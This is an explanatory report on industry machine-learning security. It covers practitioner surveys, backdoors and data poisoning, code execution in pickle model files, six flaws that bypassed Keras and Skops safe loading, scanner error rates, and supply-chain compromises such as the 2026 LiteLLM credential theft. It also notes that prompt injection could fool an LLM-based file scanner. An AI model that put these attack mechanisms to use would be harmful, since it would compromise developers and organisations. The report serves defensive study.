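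The remaining barrier was company structure, which often left nobody responsible for protecting AI systems. An attacker can plant a backdoor while one team is collecting data, and it takes effect only after another team has deployed the model. In the companies Mink and colleagues heard about, these teams often knew little about each other's work. Several data scientists assumed the data they received was safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had checked it, and they had little opportunity to test it themselves. The security department was usually separate as well, and one participant described its staff and the modellers as living in different worlds. When asked who should protect the models, different participants named security programmers, web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company.

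Most respondents to Boenisch and colleagues' survey said that a colleague, a group or a designated expert looked after the security of their models. But some respondents at companies of every size said that nobody did, which suggests that this neglect was not confined to small firms that could not afford specialists.

Of the reasons considered so far, the separation of teams best explains why some people thought security was important but still did nothing, because a modeller can believe that models need protection and think somebody else is protecting them.

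People made the same mistake about suppliers. According to Kumar and colleagues, who give no number, many security analysts expected the algorithms in TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine learning libraries, to already be secure against manipulation. The analysts were used to ordinary software from Google and Facebook, which those companies test for security flaws, and assumed that these libraries had been tested too. One of Boenisch's respondents trained models on rented cloud services and hoped the default settings would protect them. These accounts are better evidence than download choices that people assumed published components were safe, because the people stated the belief themselves. Researchers later found similar trust in the settings that are meant to make model files safe to load.

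### What a defence costs

Companies also had incentives to release products quickly and without defences. Mink and colleagues heard that projects were too short to leave time for security, and the defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. In Bieringer's study, 13 of the 14 people who answered said their company's checklist for AI projects included performance, but only six said it included security.

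Some defences also make a model less accurate. A participant who had worked on financial models said that a bank would not accept this, because it would lose money, and that the security staff would have to adapt. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse.

Grosse and colleagues describe the economic choice in general terms: a company will pay for a defence only if it costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. If C is the yearly cost of a defence that always works, p the chance of a successful attack in a year without it, and L the loss from such an attack, the defence is worth buying when

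C < p × L

Suppose that the specialists cost $2 million a year and an attack would cost $10 million. The company should hire them only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20% a year. Lost accuracy also counts towards C. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and a defence reduces the model's accuracy by one percentage point, the lender makes 1,000 more wrong decisions every year, whether or not anyone attacks. (These figures are invented.)

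Few companies could make this calculation, because they had no estimate of p. Nearly all of Mink's participants were also guessing at the cost of a defence, since they had never used one. Cost might have stopped many companies from acting once they understood the risk, but it does not explain why so few had looked into it. It would have been reason enough only where people already had a firm idea of what a small loss of accuracy was worth, as they did at the bank.

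### Few recorded incidents

Many practitioners doubted that anyone would attack them. Seven of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' study questioned whether attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked on medical AI, could not see what anybody would gain by fooling the model. Another, whose company let users upload images, conceded that some might try to get around its system but was not concerned about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it. Five never mentioned attacks on machine learning until the interviewers did. The same people accepted without question that ordinary threats such as stolen passwords were real.

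Someone who had never seen an attack could reasonably assume that AI developers were not targets, and companies did seem to respond when they saw one. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners published in 2022, found that the number of defences depended on exposure to threats or on how likely people thought they were to become a target. The causation could also run the other way, since a company with more defences may notice more attacks.

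Attacks on AI systems did happen, and Mink and colleagues list a few. In one, attackers got past the face recognition of the Chinese financial company Ant Group and impersonated its customers. In another, attackers poisoned data at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that harmless files looked malicious. A cybersecurity specialist in Bieringer's study had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, but thought they had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning and did not know they were practising it.

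### Research attacks that assumed too much access

A company that read the research might have concluded that the attacks would not work on its systems. The field's standard test measures how many slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples, a model still classifies correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that it was unclear how this test applied to models in actual use. Attackers also had options besides adversarial examples.

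Grosse and colleagues checked this in their survey of 271 practitioners, which ran from April to July 2023. They listed the access needed for each of the six attacks that researchers had studied most, and asked whether outsiders had that access to the respondent's system. Two of the six attacks target the privacy of the training data. Attackers use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in that data, and attribute inference to deduce some property of the data from the model's weights. The table gives two figures for adversarial examples because attackers can make them with or without the weights.

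| Attack | What the attacker must be able to reach | Systems that gave outsiders this access |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor planted through data | Training data, and the finished model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Adversarial examples made with the weights | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Adversarial examples made without the weights | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
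| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

The percentages are of all respondents, and about a quarter of them skipped at least one question about access, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Every attack was possible on at least one system, but the most powerful attacks, which let the attacker read the weights or edit the training data, were possible on few.

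Even where outsiders could query a model, they often could not make as many queries as the research required. About 37% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, 13% set a limit of 100 or more, and 16% set no limit. The rest did not answer. Of 40 papers on model extraction, 35 needed at least 100 queries. A limit of 100 queries would still not protect the simplest models, such as the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues had copied with an average of 41 queries.

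Researchers also assumed that attackers could poison a large share of the training data, and in most of the papers they altered between 10% and 30% of it. Companies tended to get either very little of their training data or a large part of it from public sources.

Company models also had fewer inputs than the image classifiers on which researchers liked to test. Just over half of the respondents worked with between 10 and 1,000 inputs per example, whereas even a tiny colour photograph has about 3,000. Fewer inputs make it harder to fool a model by adding up changes too small to notice. The linear model described earlier had 1,000 inputs, and changes of 0.01 shifted its score by 5. With 50 inputs and the same average weight of 0.5, they would shift it by only

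0.01 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25

The defender's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because a fraudster can make larger changes to a loan application than an attacker can make to a picture of a stop sign. The altered picture must still look like a stop sign, but nobody compares a false loan application with a true one.

Research may have exaggerated the danger from outsiders sending queries, but the survey doesn't suggest that it exaggerated the danger from suppliers. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from somebody else and trained it further, and 88.8% used open-source code. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who publishes a backdoored model doesn't need access to a company's training data, because the company installs the backdoor itself. An attacker might also alter public data before a company collects it. Among the respondents who kept their training data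 closed to outsiders, about one in six had taken more than half of it from public sources.

### Was it reasonable to do nothing?

The best-known case that practitioners had their priorities right is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and a team that included people from industry. Gradients can be used to make adversarial examples, but according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify any real attacker who used them this way. Criminals used whatever took little effort. To get a fake login page past a detector, for example, phishers could crop or blur the logo of the company they were imitating.

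The argument is especially strong for programs that watch a network for intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives several reasons why attackers would struggle to use gradients against these programs. Attackers don't have the deployed model's weights, the system isn't built to answer strangers' queries, and the properties of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one without affecting the rest. The paper recommends worrying about simpler alterations that require no knowledge of the model.

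A company that spent money or gave up accuracy for a defence in 2019 might have got very little in return, since researchers soon broke most of those on offer. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were targeted phishing e-mails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". This was probably a sound ranking at the time for a company with a limited budget.

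The main reply is that an attack nobody monitors for goes unrecorded. If n companies each face a probability p of attack in a year, and a company notices an attack with probability d, the expected number of recorded attacks is

n × p × d

If 1,000 companies each have a 5% chance of being attacked in a year, there will be about 50 attacks, but if companies notice only one in 50, only one will become known. If no company monitors its models, d is close to zero and the record will be almost empty whether attacks are rare or common. None of Mink's 21 participants monitored for attacks. A low number of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence about p, which a company needs to know to decide whether a defence is worth its cost.

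Attackers can also find weaknesses without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges the argument that real attackers do not compute them, but responds that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Such a search usually needs more attempts, but the fraudsters Bieringer's specialist described had found gaps without any theory. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise observed that phishers got past a machine-learning detector.

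On balance, most companies were justified in not buying defences against gradient-based attacks. It is much harder to justify having no one responsible for a model's security and no record of how people used it. Assigning responsibility and keeping records would not have reduced accuracy, and the records would have helped companies judge whether they needed the expensive defences. Keeping records has drawbacks, including the privacy risk of storing customers' queries. The reasons for not buying defences against gradient-based attacks also do not excuse failing to check suppliers, because an attacker who tampers with a package or a published model may not need gradients.

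### What experts recommended in 2023

In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center brought together experts on AI, security and law. Micah Musser and colleagues published the group's conclusions in April 2023 as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They recommended that companies manage security risks throughout the life of an AI system and try extending their existing security processes to cover weaknesses in models, rather than building a separate process for AI. This would reduce the separation between teams, since security staff would have to learn about models and deal with the people who build them.

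They also asked companies to share information about attacks. This would address the lack of recorded attacks, but only if companies detected them and were willing to admit to them. They recommended that governments fund open-source security tools and provide places to test models or ways to audit them, so that less would depend on written standards alone. They saw no need yet to change the laws against hacking.

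The practitioner studies produced similar but more practical advice. Kumar and colleagues wanted a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that security analysts already used for ordinary break-ins. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the original, later published one. Free tools for testing models were also available by 2023, but none of Mink's 21 participants had heard of any. Several said they would look for protection in the libraries and cloud platforms they already used. Mink and colleagues therefore urged toolmakers to build defences into those products. They also advised companies to name someone responsible for each model's security and to start with light monitoring, which reduces accuracy only slightly and shows whether stronger measures are needed.

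### Which findings have held up since 2025

Later work repeats several of these findings without testing them again. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) relies on the earlier studies, including Boenisch's 2020 survey, when it describes practitioners' awareness as generally quite low. It also repeats the observation that researchers concentrate on adversarial examples while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection repeats the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that no known attacker uses gradients against such systems.

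*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is the closest match to the earlier surveys among sources of new data on individual practitioners. In its questionnaire, respondents rated how relevant security is to machine learning and said whether they had met a security problem in a project. These questions only partly overlap with those in the earlier surveys, so the results can be compared only loosely with the 24% who had heard of none of Boenisch's four attacks. Companies' own reports of their awareness in 2025 and 2026 are also a different measure.

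Nobody appears to have repeated Kumar's interviews with 28 organisations, Mink's study of the three barriers or Grosse's survey of who can access AI systems. Grosse's survey is probably the most out of date. The team excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and warned that patterns of access would change. Many companies have since let customers type whatever they like into language models, and have connected those models to e-mails and web pages written by strangers. Grosse's finding that almost half of systems accepted no outside queries in early 2023 is therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots.

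## Model files that can run code, 2021 to 2026

Almost half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents built on somebody else's model, which requires opening a file that a stranger made. The model may have a backdoor, but many kinds of model file can also run a program on the computer that opens them. That program can copy the user's passwords for an attacker while the model works normally.

### How a file can contain instructions

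In a computer's memory, a trained model is a set of connected objects, such as arrays of weights, the layers that use them and settings. Serialization saves these objects to a file, and loading software rebuilds them from it. Some file formats store a description of the objects, for example "a grid of 1,000 by 500 numbers, as follows", while others store a list of steps for the loading software to carry out.

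Pickle, the format that comes with Python, stores data as steps for the loading software to carry out. Most steps are harmless, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds that an attacker can use. A step can import a function from a Python library on the machine, call a function with values stored in the file, or alter an object that already exists. In a harmless file, these steps might import the function that creates an array and call it with the array's size and contents. An attacker's file can instead import the function that runs operating-system commands. The loading software carries out the steps in order without checking whether a model would need them, so the command runs during loading, before the user has run the model, and with the permissions of the person who opened the file.

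Pickle files can run code by design. Because the format can call any function, it can save almost any Python object, including kinds that did not exist when pickle was written. That suited researchers who kept inventing new kinds of model. PyTorch adopted pickle for saving models, as did scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler methods such as decision trees.

### A warning that one-line downloads hid

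Python's developers have long warned in the documentation against opening pickle files from untrusted sources. The warning was easy to follow while people mostly opened files they or their colleagues had saved. Model hubs made it normal to open strangers' files, and also hid the opening step. A user can now write one line of Python containing a model's name, and the software finds, downloads and opens the file. That line doesn't mention pickle, and someone who would never run a stranger's program may think of the download as data.

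On PyTorch Hub, the one line also downloads a repository from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and runs the loading code it finds there. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that PyTorch Hub does not scan that code or check that it is intact.

Security specialists had recognised the problem by 2021, when the company Trail of Bits released Fickling, a tool for analysing pickle files. Safer formats followed, but pickle remains in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. One of the files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

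### Leaving the instructions out

The simplest defence is a file format that cannot contain executable code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, stores a model's weights as arrays of numbers with their names and sizes. The user's own software must supply the architecture, the code that determines what to do with those numbers. The risk falls a great deal if the architecture is standard, because the user probably already has that code, but if it is new, the user may have to get the code from the same stranger who supplied the weights. Digregorio and colleagues therefore say that sharing only the weights shifts the problem of trust without removing it.

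PyTorch's developers instead restricted what the loading software will do. With the setting `weights_only` switched on, the software still reads pickle but accepts only steps that rebuild arrays and other basic values. This became the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. The setting has the same limitation as safetensors, because the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else. The restricted loader can also have bugs. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed one that, in versions before 2.6, let a crafted file run code even with the setting on.

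Restrictions on loading can also block harmless models, and users whose models don't load may switch the protection off. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in 2025, tries to fit the rules to each model by analysing the source code of the library that produced it. It works out which functions a harmless file from that library would need and blocks all others during loading. In its designers' evaluation, it still blocked 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 from YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in pictures. YOLO files often use a general-purpose function that fetches a named part of any Python object, and attackers can use the same function.

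ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, describes a complete model using a fixed list of mathematical operations. Like the other defences, it is safer because it limits what a file can describe. Scikit-learn's developers call it the most secure option they offer, but they recommend it only for running a finished model, and many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it.

### Six flaws in "safe" loading

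Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for sharing scikit-learn models, let users save a complete model in a file and load it in one step, with protection against hostile code. Both describe the model in JSON, a text format for structured data. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that is meant to block custom code stored in the file. Skops lists any object types that aren't trusted by default, for the user to approve.

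In a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Digregorio and colleagues tested how well this works. They began with the documentation of five widely used frameworks: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Security varied even within a framework. XGBoost's JSON files contain no code, because the library already defines the structure of its models, but its developers recommend pickle to people who want to keep all the training settings. Of the five hubs the team compared, Hugging Face had documented scanning, while Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub had none.

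The team then read the source code of Keras and Skops and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each. All six let a crafted file run code of the attacker's choice.

Keras looked up each layer by the name given in the model file and accepted ordinary Python functions in place of layers. In version 3.9, the developers allowed only trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers got round this by using functions within Keras, including one that turns safe mode off partway through loading. The remaining flaw was easy to exploit because Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for files in the older HDF5 format, without telling the user.

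Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops checked one part of the description but acted on another when loading, so a user could approve a harmless-looking type and get something quite different. The third appeared when a user created a model card, a page of information about a model. If the model file was not in the expected format, Skops opened it without warning, using a tool based on pickle.

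These results suggest that holding only data does not make a text format safe. The loading software builds working objects from the description in the file, and a description flexible enough to cover any model is close to being a program.

The developers fixed all six flaws. One of the Keras flaws, CVE-2025-1550, was the first in safe mode to be added to the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The lack of earlier entries was poor evidence that safe mode worked. In February 2024 somebody had reported a related weakness through a bug-bounty site, which pays for such reports, and the site appears to have rejected it. Keras's developers fixed that weakness in January 2025 without publishing a warning.

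Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, at first declined to treat the HDF5 problem as something to fix. It told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary and that "models are code". The Keras developers fixed the problem anyway.

A fix protects only those who install it. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9 came out, it was the most downloaded version, but the next two were from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Automated systems probably made many of these downloads, so the counts don't correspond directly to numbers of users.

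### What users made of the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruiting them through social media and direct contact without mentioning security. Of the 62 people who finished the survey, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the team analysed only their answers. Nine of these were cybersecurity specialists. Participants saw four short scripts for loading a shared model, rated how comfortable they would be running each one, and chose or wrote down their concerns.

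| Script | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried that the file could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The extra comfort was partly justified, because safe mode blocks the easiest attacks. But with safe mode on, 40 of the 44 participants who were not security specialists had no concern about the file running code. The names of the settings may also have affected how much people worried. Far fewer people worried about loading an unrestricted PyTorch file than about loading a Keras file with safe mode off, although the two are about equally dangerous. The risk of switching off a setting is more obvious when it is called "safe mode" than when it is called "weights only".

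The participants were a small group of volunteers, and the list of possible concerns may have reminded them about security. Still, their answers are fairly direct evidence about the assumption that published components are safe to use. Most knew that a model file could run code, and most stopped worrying when a setting appeared to prevent this. Of the 53, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

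### How well the scanners work

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and displays the most severe verdict. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a demonstration of each of the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never reached a verdict on the sixth because one scanner left it in a queue. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which Hugging Face promotes but none of its scanners supported. One scanner recognised a pickle file only after the team changed the ending of its name. Hugging Face also labelled a harmless Keras file "Unsafe", although the custom layer it contained did nothing.

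False alarms are common because most pickle scanners judge a file by the names of the functions it imports. A name alone doesn't distinguish an attack from a harmless YOLO model that uses the same function. Qin and colleagues measured the errors on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
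| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Each scanner's error rates cover only the files it could read. Fickling's very high false-alarm rate comes from its default settings, which allow only a few built-in functions.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If m is the share of files that are malicious, a the share of harmless files that a scanner flags and b the share of malicious files it misses, the share of alerts that are correct is

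m(1 − b) / (m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a)

Suppose, for illustration, that one file in 1,000 is malicious. With PickleScan's error rates, about one alert in 288 would be correct. A person who has checked a few dozen alerts and found no malicious files will probably start to ignore them. With DITTO's error rates, about one alert in eight would be correct.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, works through a pickle file's steps without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then passes the suspicious steps and those leading up to them to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal loading. This takes about four seconds per file, while the other scanners take a fraction of a second. Its results deserve some caution because the team assembled the test collection itself and included attacks it had devised. They also depend heavily on the choice of language model. With GPT-4.1-nano,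 a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker could also add text to a file to make the language model classify it as harmless. DITTO withstood the team's preliminary test of this, but that is weak evidence because defences against prompt injection have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

Another approach is to run the model and watch what it does to the computer. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) reasoned that models built with the same framework behave very similarly. Loading one from disk normally means reading files and reserving memory, so a model in any format that contacts a remote server while loading is suspicious. They built lists of normal behaviour from about 1,600 harmless models, then tested their tool on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstrations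 of attacks and 334 models from an earlier study. They reported no false alarms and no missed attacks.

Monitoring a model's behaviour can also catch attacks that begin after loading, when somebody uses the model. But it detects only what happens during monitoring. Malware has often stayed inactive under observation or until a certain date, and a malicious model could do the same. Anyone using this method should also run the model on an isolated machine, because an attack has to run before it can be detected.

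### Alerts, demonstrations and real attacks

Counts of scanner alerts can overstate the number of malicious models. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Many of these alerts may be false. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found that all 21 were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO. The team also inspected 685 pickle files without a valid scan result and found nothing malicious. They did not inspect all of the thousands labelled "safe" or "caution", and a sample of popular repositories may miss an attacker's repository that few people use.

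Zhao and colleagues, whose 2024 study Digregorio and colleagues cite, monitored Hugging Face for three months and identified 91 malicious models and several datasets with malicious scripts. But researchers' lists of malicious files can include harmless demonstrations. The 24 files that DITTO missed with the smaller language model, for example, only did things like print a message. Qin and colleagues also removed one file from an earlier collection of malicious models because it proved harmless when they ran it. The published evidence therefore supports a figure of perhaps a hundred malicious models, with tens of thousands more suspected. Neither figure measures how many people opened such a model.

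### How flagged models spread

A dangerous model file does harm only when someone loads it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched other people's work for 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in public code on GitHub, mentioned 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories. Developers had used 136 of them as the starting point for 419 further models. Another 657 appeared, sometimes several together, in 1,239 Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

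One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and developers had made 24 new models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors.

These figures measure how widely flagged models spread, and treating them as a count of attacks would overstate the danger. The most frequently mentioned model is published by Hugging Face itself for testing software. The model with the most direct descendants, 100, is Ultralytics' YOLO11, which Qin and colleagues list among the harmless models that scanners wrongly flag. A mention in code also doesn't prove that the program loads the model.

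Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files to see how programmers used the models. Some passed the model's name straight to a loading function, while others stored it in a variable or passed it through functions of their own. Many programs made a choice before loading, such as whether to use a copy already on the machine. The researchers found no pattern in which the program checked where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it. However, they looked for the most common patterns in each framework, so they could have missed checks that few programmers make.

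In a closer analysis of the most relevant frameworks, 553 of 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model lacked protection against the problem in question. That count is probably too high, because the team generally treated a setting as missing if the programmer hadn't written it out. Keras's safe mode and restricted loading in recent versions of PyTorch are on by default, so some of these programs may have been protected without an explicit setting. In 48 places, however, the programmer had explicitly allowed the model's repository to run its own code.

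The study also helps explain why hub warnings have so little effect. Hugging Face shows them on a model's web page, but a program that requests the model by name never displays that page. Many frameworks rely on the same few Hugging Face download functions, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting warnings in those functions. The warnings could then reach many more users, but at today's false-alarm rates, users might learn to ignore them.

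### Attacks that leave the weights alone

A user can download weights in a safe format and still lose control of the computer, because an attacker doesn't need to touch the weights, as the 48 cases of explicit permission show. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and similar systems, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that lets a repository supply its own Python code, so a user who turns it on is choosing to run a stranger's program. Developers of new architectures need something like this because the library doesn't yet contain their code.

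Other files in a repository can change the answers that a model's users see. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the wrapper (the code that prepares a model's input and formats its answer) and a settings file that it reads. Neither looked suspicious alone, but together they made the wrapper change the model's answers. The team demonstrated this on fifteen language and vision-language systems without changing any weights, so a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong. This was a laboratory test, and the attack seems awkward to carry out in practice because the victim has to adopt the altered wrapper and somebody has to supply a secret key to the running system. An attacker who could arrange both would probably have simpler options.

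An attacker can sometimes replace a model by taking over its name. On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of the owner's account name and the model's own name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same account name and publish a different model under the old full name. Programs that still request the old name then receive the new model. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed, and got its own code to run on both.

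Users can guard against this by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a repository by an identifier computed from its contents. The new owner of an old name cannot reproduce that identifier with different files, so the download fails. Hugging Face recommends pinning but does not require it.

Pinning does not help people who choose the wrong repository. In 2026 somebody published a repository that posed as an OpenAI release, to deceive users rather than as a researcher's test. Anyone who trusted the name and pinned the version would have kept downloading the impostor's files. A digital signature could have shown that OpenAI had not published the repository, but only to users who checked.

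## Compromised packages and release pipelines, 2022 to 2026

People chose to download the fake OpenAI repository, but installers fetch most software packages automatically, so an attacker who compromises a package can reach people who have never heard of it.

### How packages arrive and what they can reach

Suppose an engineer at the broadband company installs a framework for building agents. The framework lists the packages it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions, such as "LiteLLM, 1.80 or later". The installer normally downloads the newest version in the range, then does the same for the packages that version needs, until nothing is missing. Installing one framework may therefore bring in a hundred packages. If somebody publishes a malicious version of any of them, the next installation will probably fetch it because it is the newest.

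The risk grows with the number of packages. If each of n packages has an independent chance p of a compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 packages and a p of one in 10,000 (both figures invented), this comes to about 2% a year.

How much a malicious package can steal depends on where it runs. LiteLLM is a gateway, like the one in front of the broadband company's chatbot, and works with models from many providers. A company can keep its real OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon keys there and give each application its own limited key, which makes it easier to set budgets and cancel access. But an intruder finds all the real keys in one place, which is why Trend Micro describes such gateways as valuable to attackers even in campaigns not aimed at AI.

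The machines that run release pipelines need credentials for publishing the software, as well as keys to the source code and the company's cloud systems. Engineers often supply these as environment variables, which any program on the machine can usually read. A tool that only checks spelling in the code may therefore be able to read the publishing credentials.

### PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

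In December 2022 the test builds of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team hosted on its own server. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer used PyPI's copy by default. People who installed the Linux test builds between 25 and 30 December got a program that collected files, including the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and sent them out. The stable releases were unaffected. The PyTorch team renamed the package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

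In December 2024 an attacker compromised the release pipeline of Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO models. The attacker proposed a change to the company's public code from a branch whose name contained a command, and an automated script ran the command when it copied the name into a command line. The attacker then got the pipeline to publish two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner, although the source code on GitHub remained clean. A few days later two more malicious versions appeared, uploaded with a stolen PyPI token (a string that a program presents instead of a password) that nobody had cancelled. Attackers used hijacked pipelines and stolen tokens again in 2026.

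### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports that a criminal group known as TeamPCP obtained credentials in early March that let it change Aqua's code. Aqua noticed but replaced only some of its credentials, so the group kept its access. On 19 March it published an infected version of Trivy. It also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, as Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes. Pipelines that specified an older version by its label could then get the malware too.

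LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed Trivy, a scanner that had been infected. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the scanner could read the build machine's environment, which gave TeamPCP the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. A scanner needs access only to the code it checks. Had LiteLLM applied least privilege and run the scan on a separate machine without the publishing tokens, the attack would probably have gone no further than that machine.

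At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In the first version, the malware was in the gateway's own code. The second added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. When Python starts, it reads the .pth files in its package folder for other places to look for code, and runs any line in them that begins with "import". The malware could therefore run whenever Python started on a machine with 1.82.8 installed, even for an unrelated program.

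The malware gathered cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. One of the addresses it used, models.litellm.cloud, resembles LiteLLM's but is not. The attack was discovered because the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, then found that the two versions had no matching release on GitHub. They were up for 40 minutes, and might have stayed up longer if the malware had been better written.

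Many victims had not deliberately installed LiteLLM. SOCRadar, a security company, names five AI tools that could install it as a dependency, including MLflow and CrewAI. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run) were safe, because the team had specified the exact version of each package in it.

### What the thieves took in March

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153GB archive of 433,909 files from the attack. The company linked 118,829 of the build-machine records to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The archive is large partly because pipelines reinstall packages on every run, with nobody watching.

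CloudSEK (2026), another security company, reported more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations and about 434,000 pipelines. The pipeline figure almost matches the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive. A pipeline that ran several times in those 40 minutes could have left several files, so the number of separate pipelines may be lower.

Neither company claimed that 2,500 organisations had suffered a break-in. CloudSEK stressed that finding an organisation in its data did not prove a breach. The names are also uncertain. One record contained an e-mail address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers listed in it belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Many other files had no identifiable owner, so some organisations may have lost credentials without being on any list. The researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed that data from several victims was genuine but did not name them.

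An advisory on Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, had told users in March to replace every credential LiteLLM could reach. Uninstalling the package was not enough because the thieves already had copies of the credentials. By August, some users still had not replaced theirs. Xakep reports that a large American technology company assured Beaumont it had changed all its secrets long ago, but he tested the old ones and found that nearly all still worked.

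### What the usual safeguards prove

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, though none of the safeguards on its own shows that a release is safe. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an article in a German trade magazine, lists a private repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials, signed Docker images and an approval account tied to one laptop in the office.

Users can pin packages as well as models. The simplest method fixes only the version number, while a stricter method also records the file's hash, or checksum, and rejects any download whose checksum differs. As with training data, a matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the user chose, and that file may already have been malicious. Pinning by label alone is weaker because some services allow labels to be moved to different code, as happened with Trivy.

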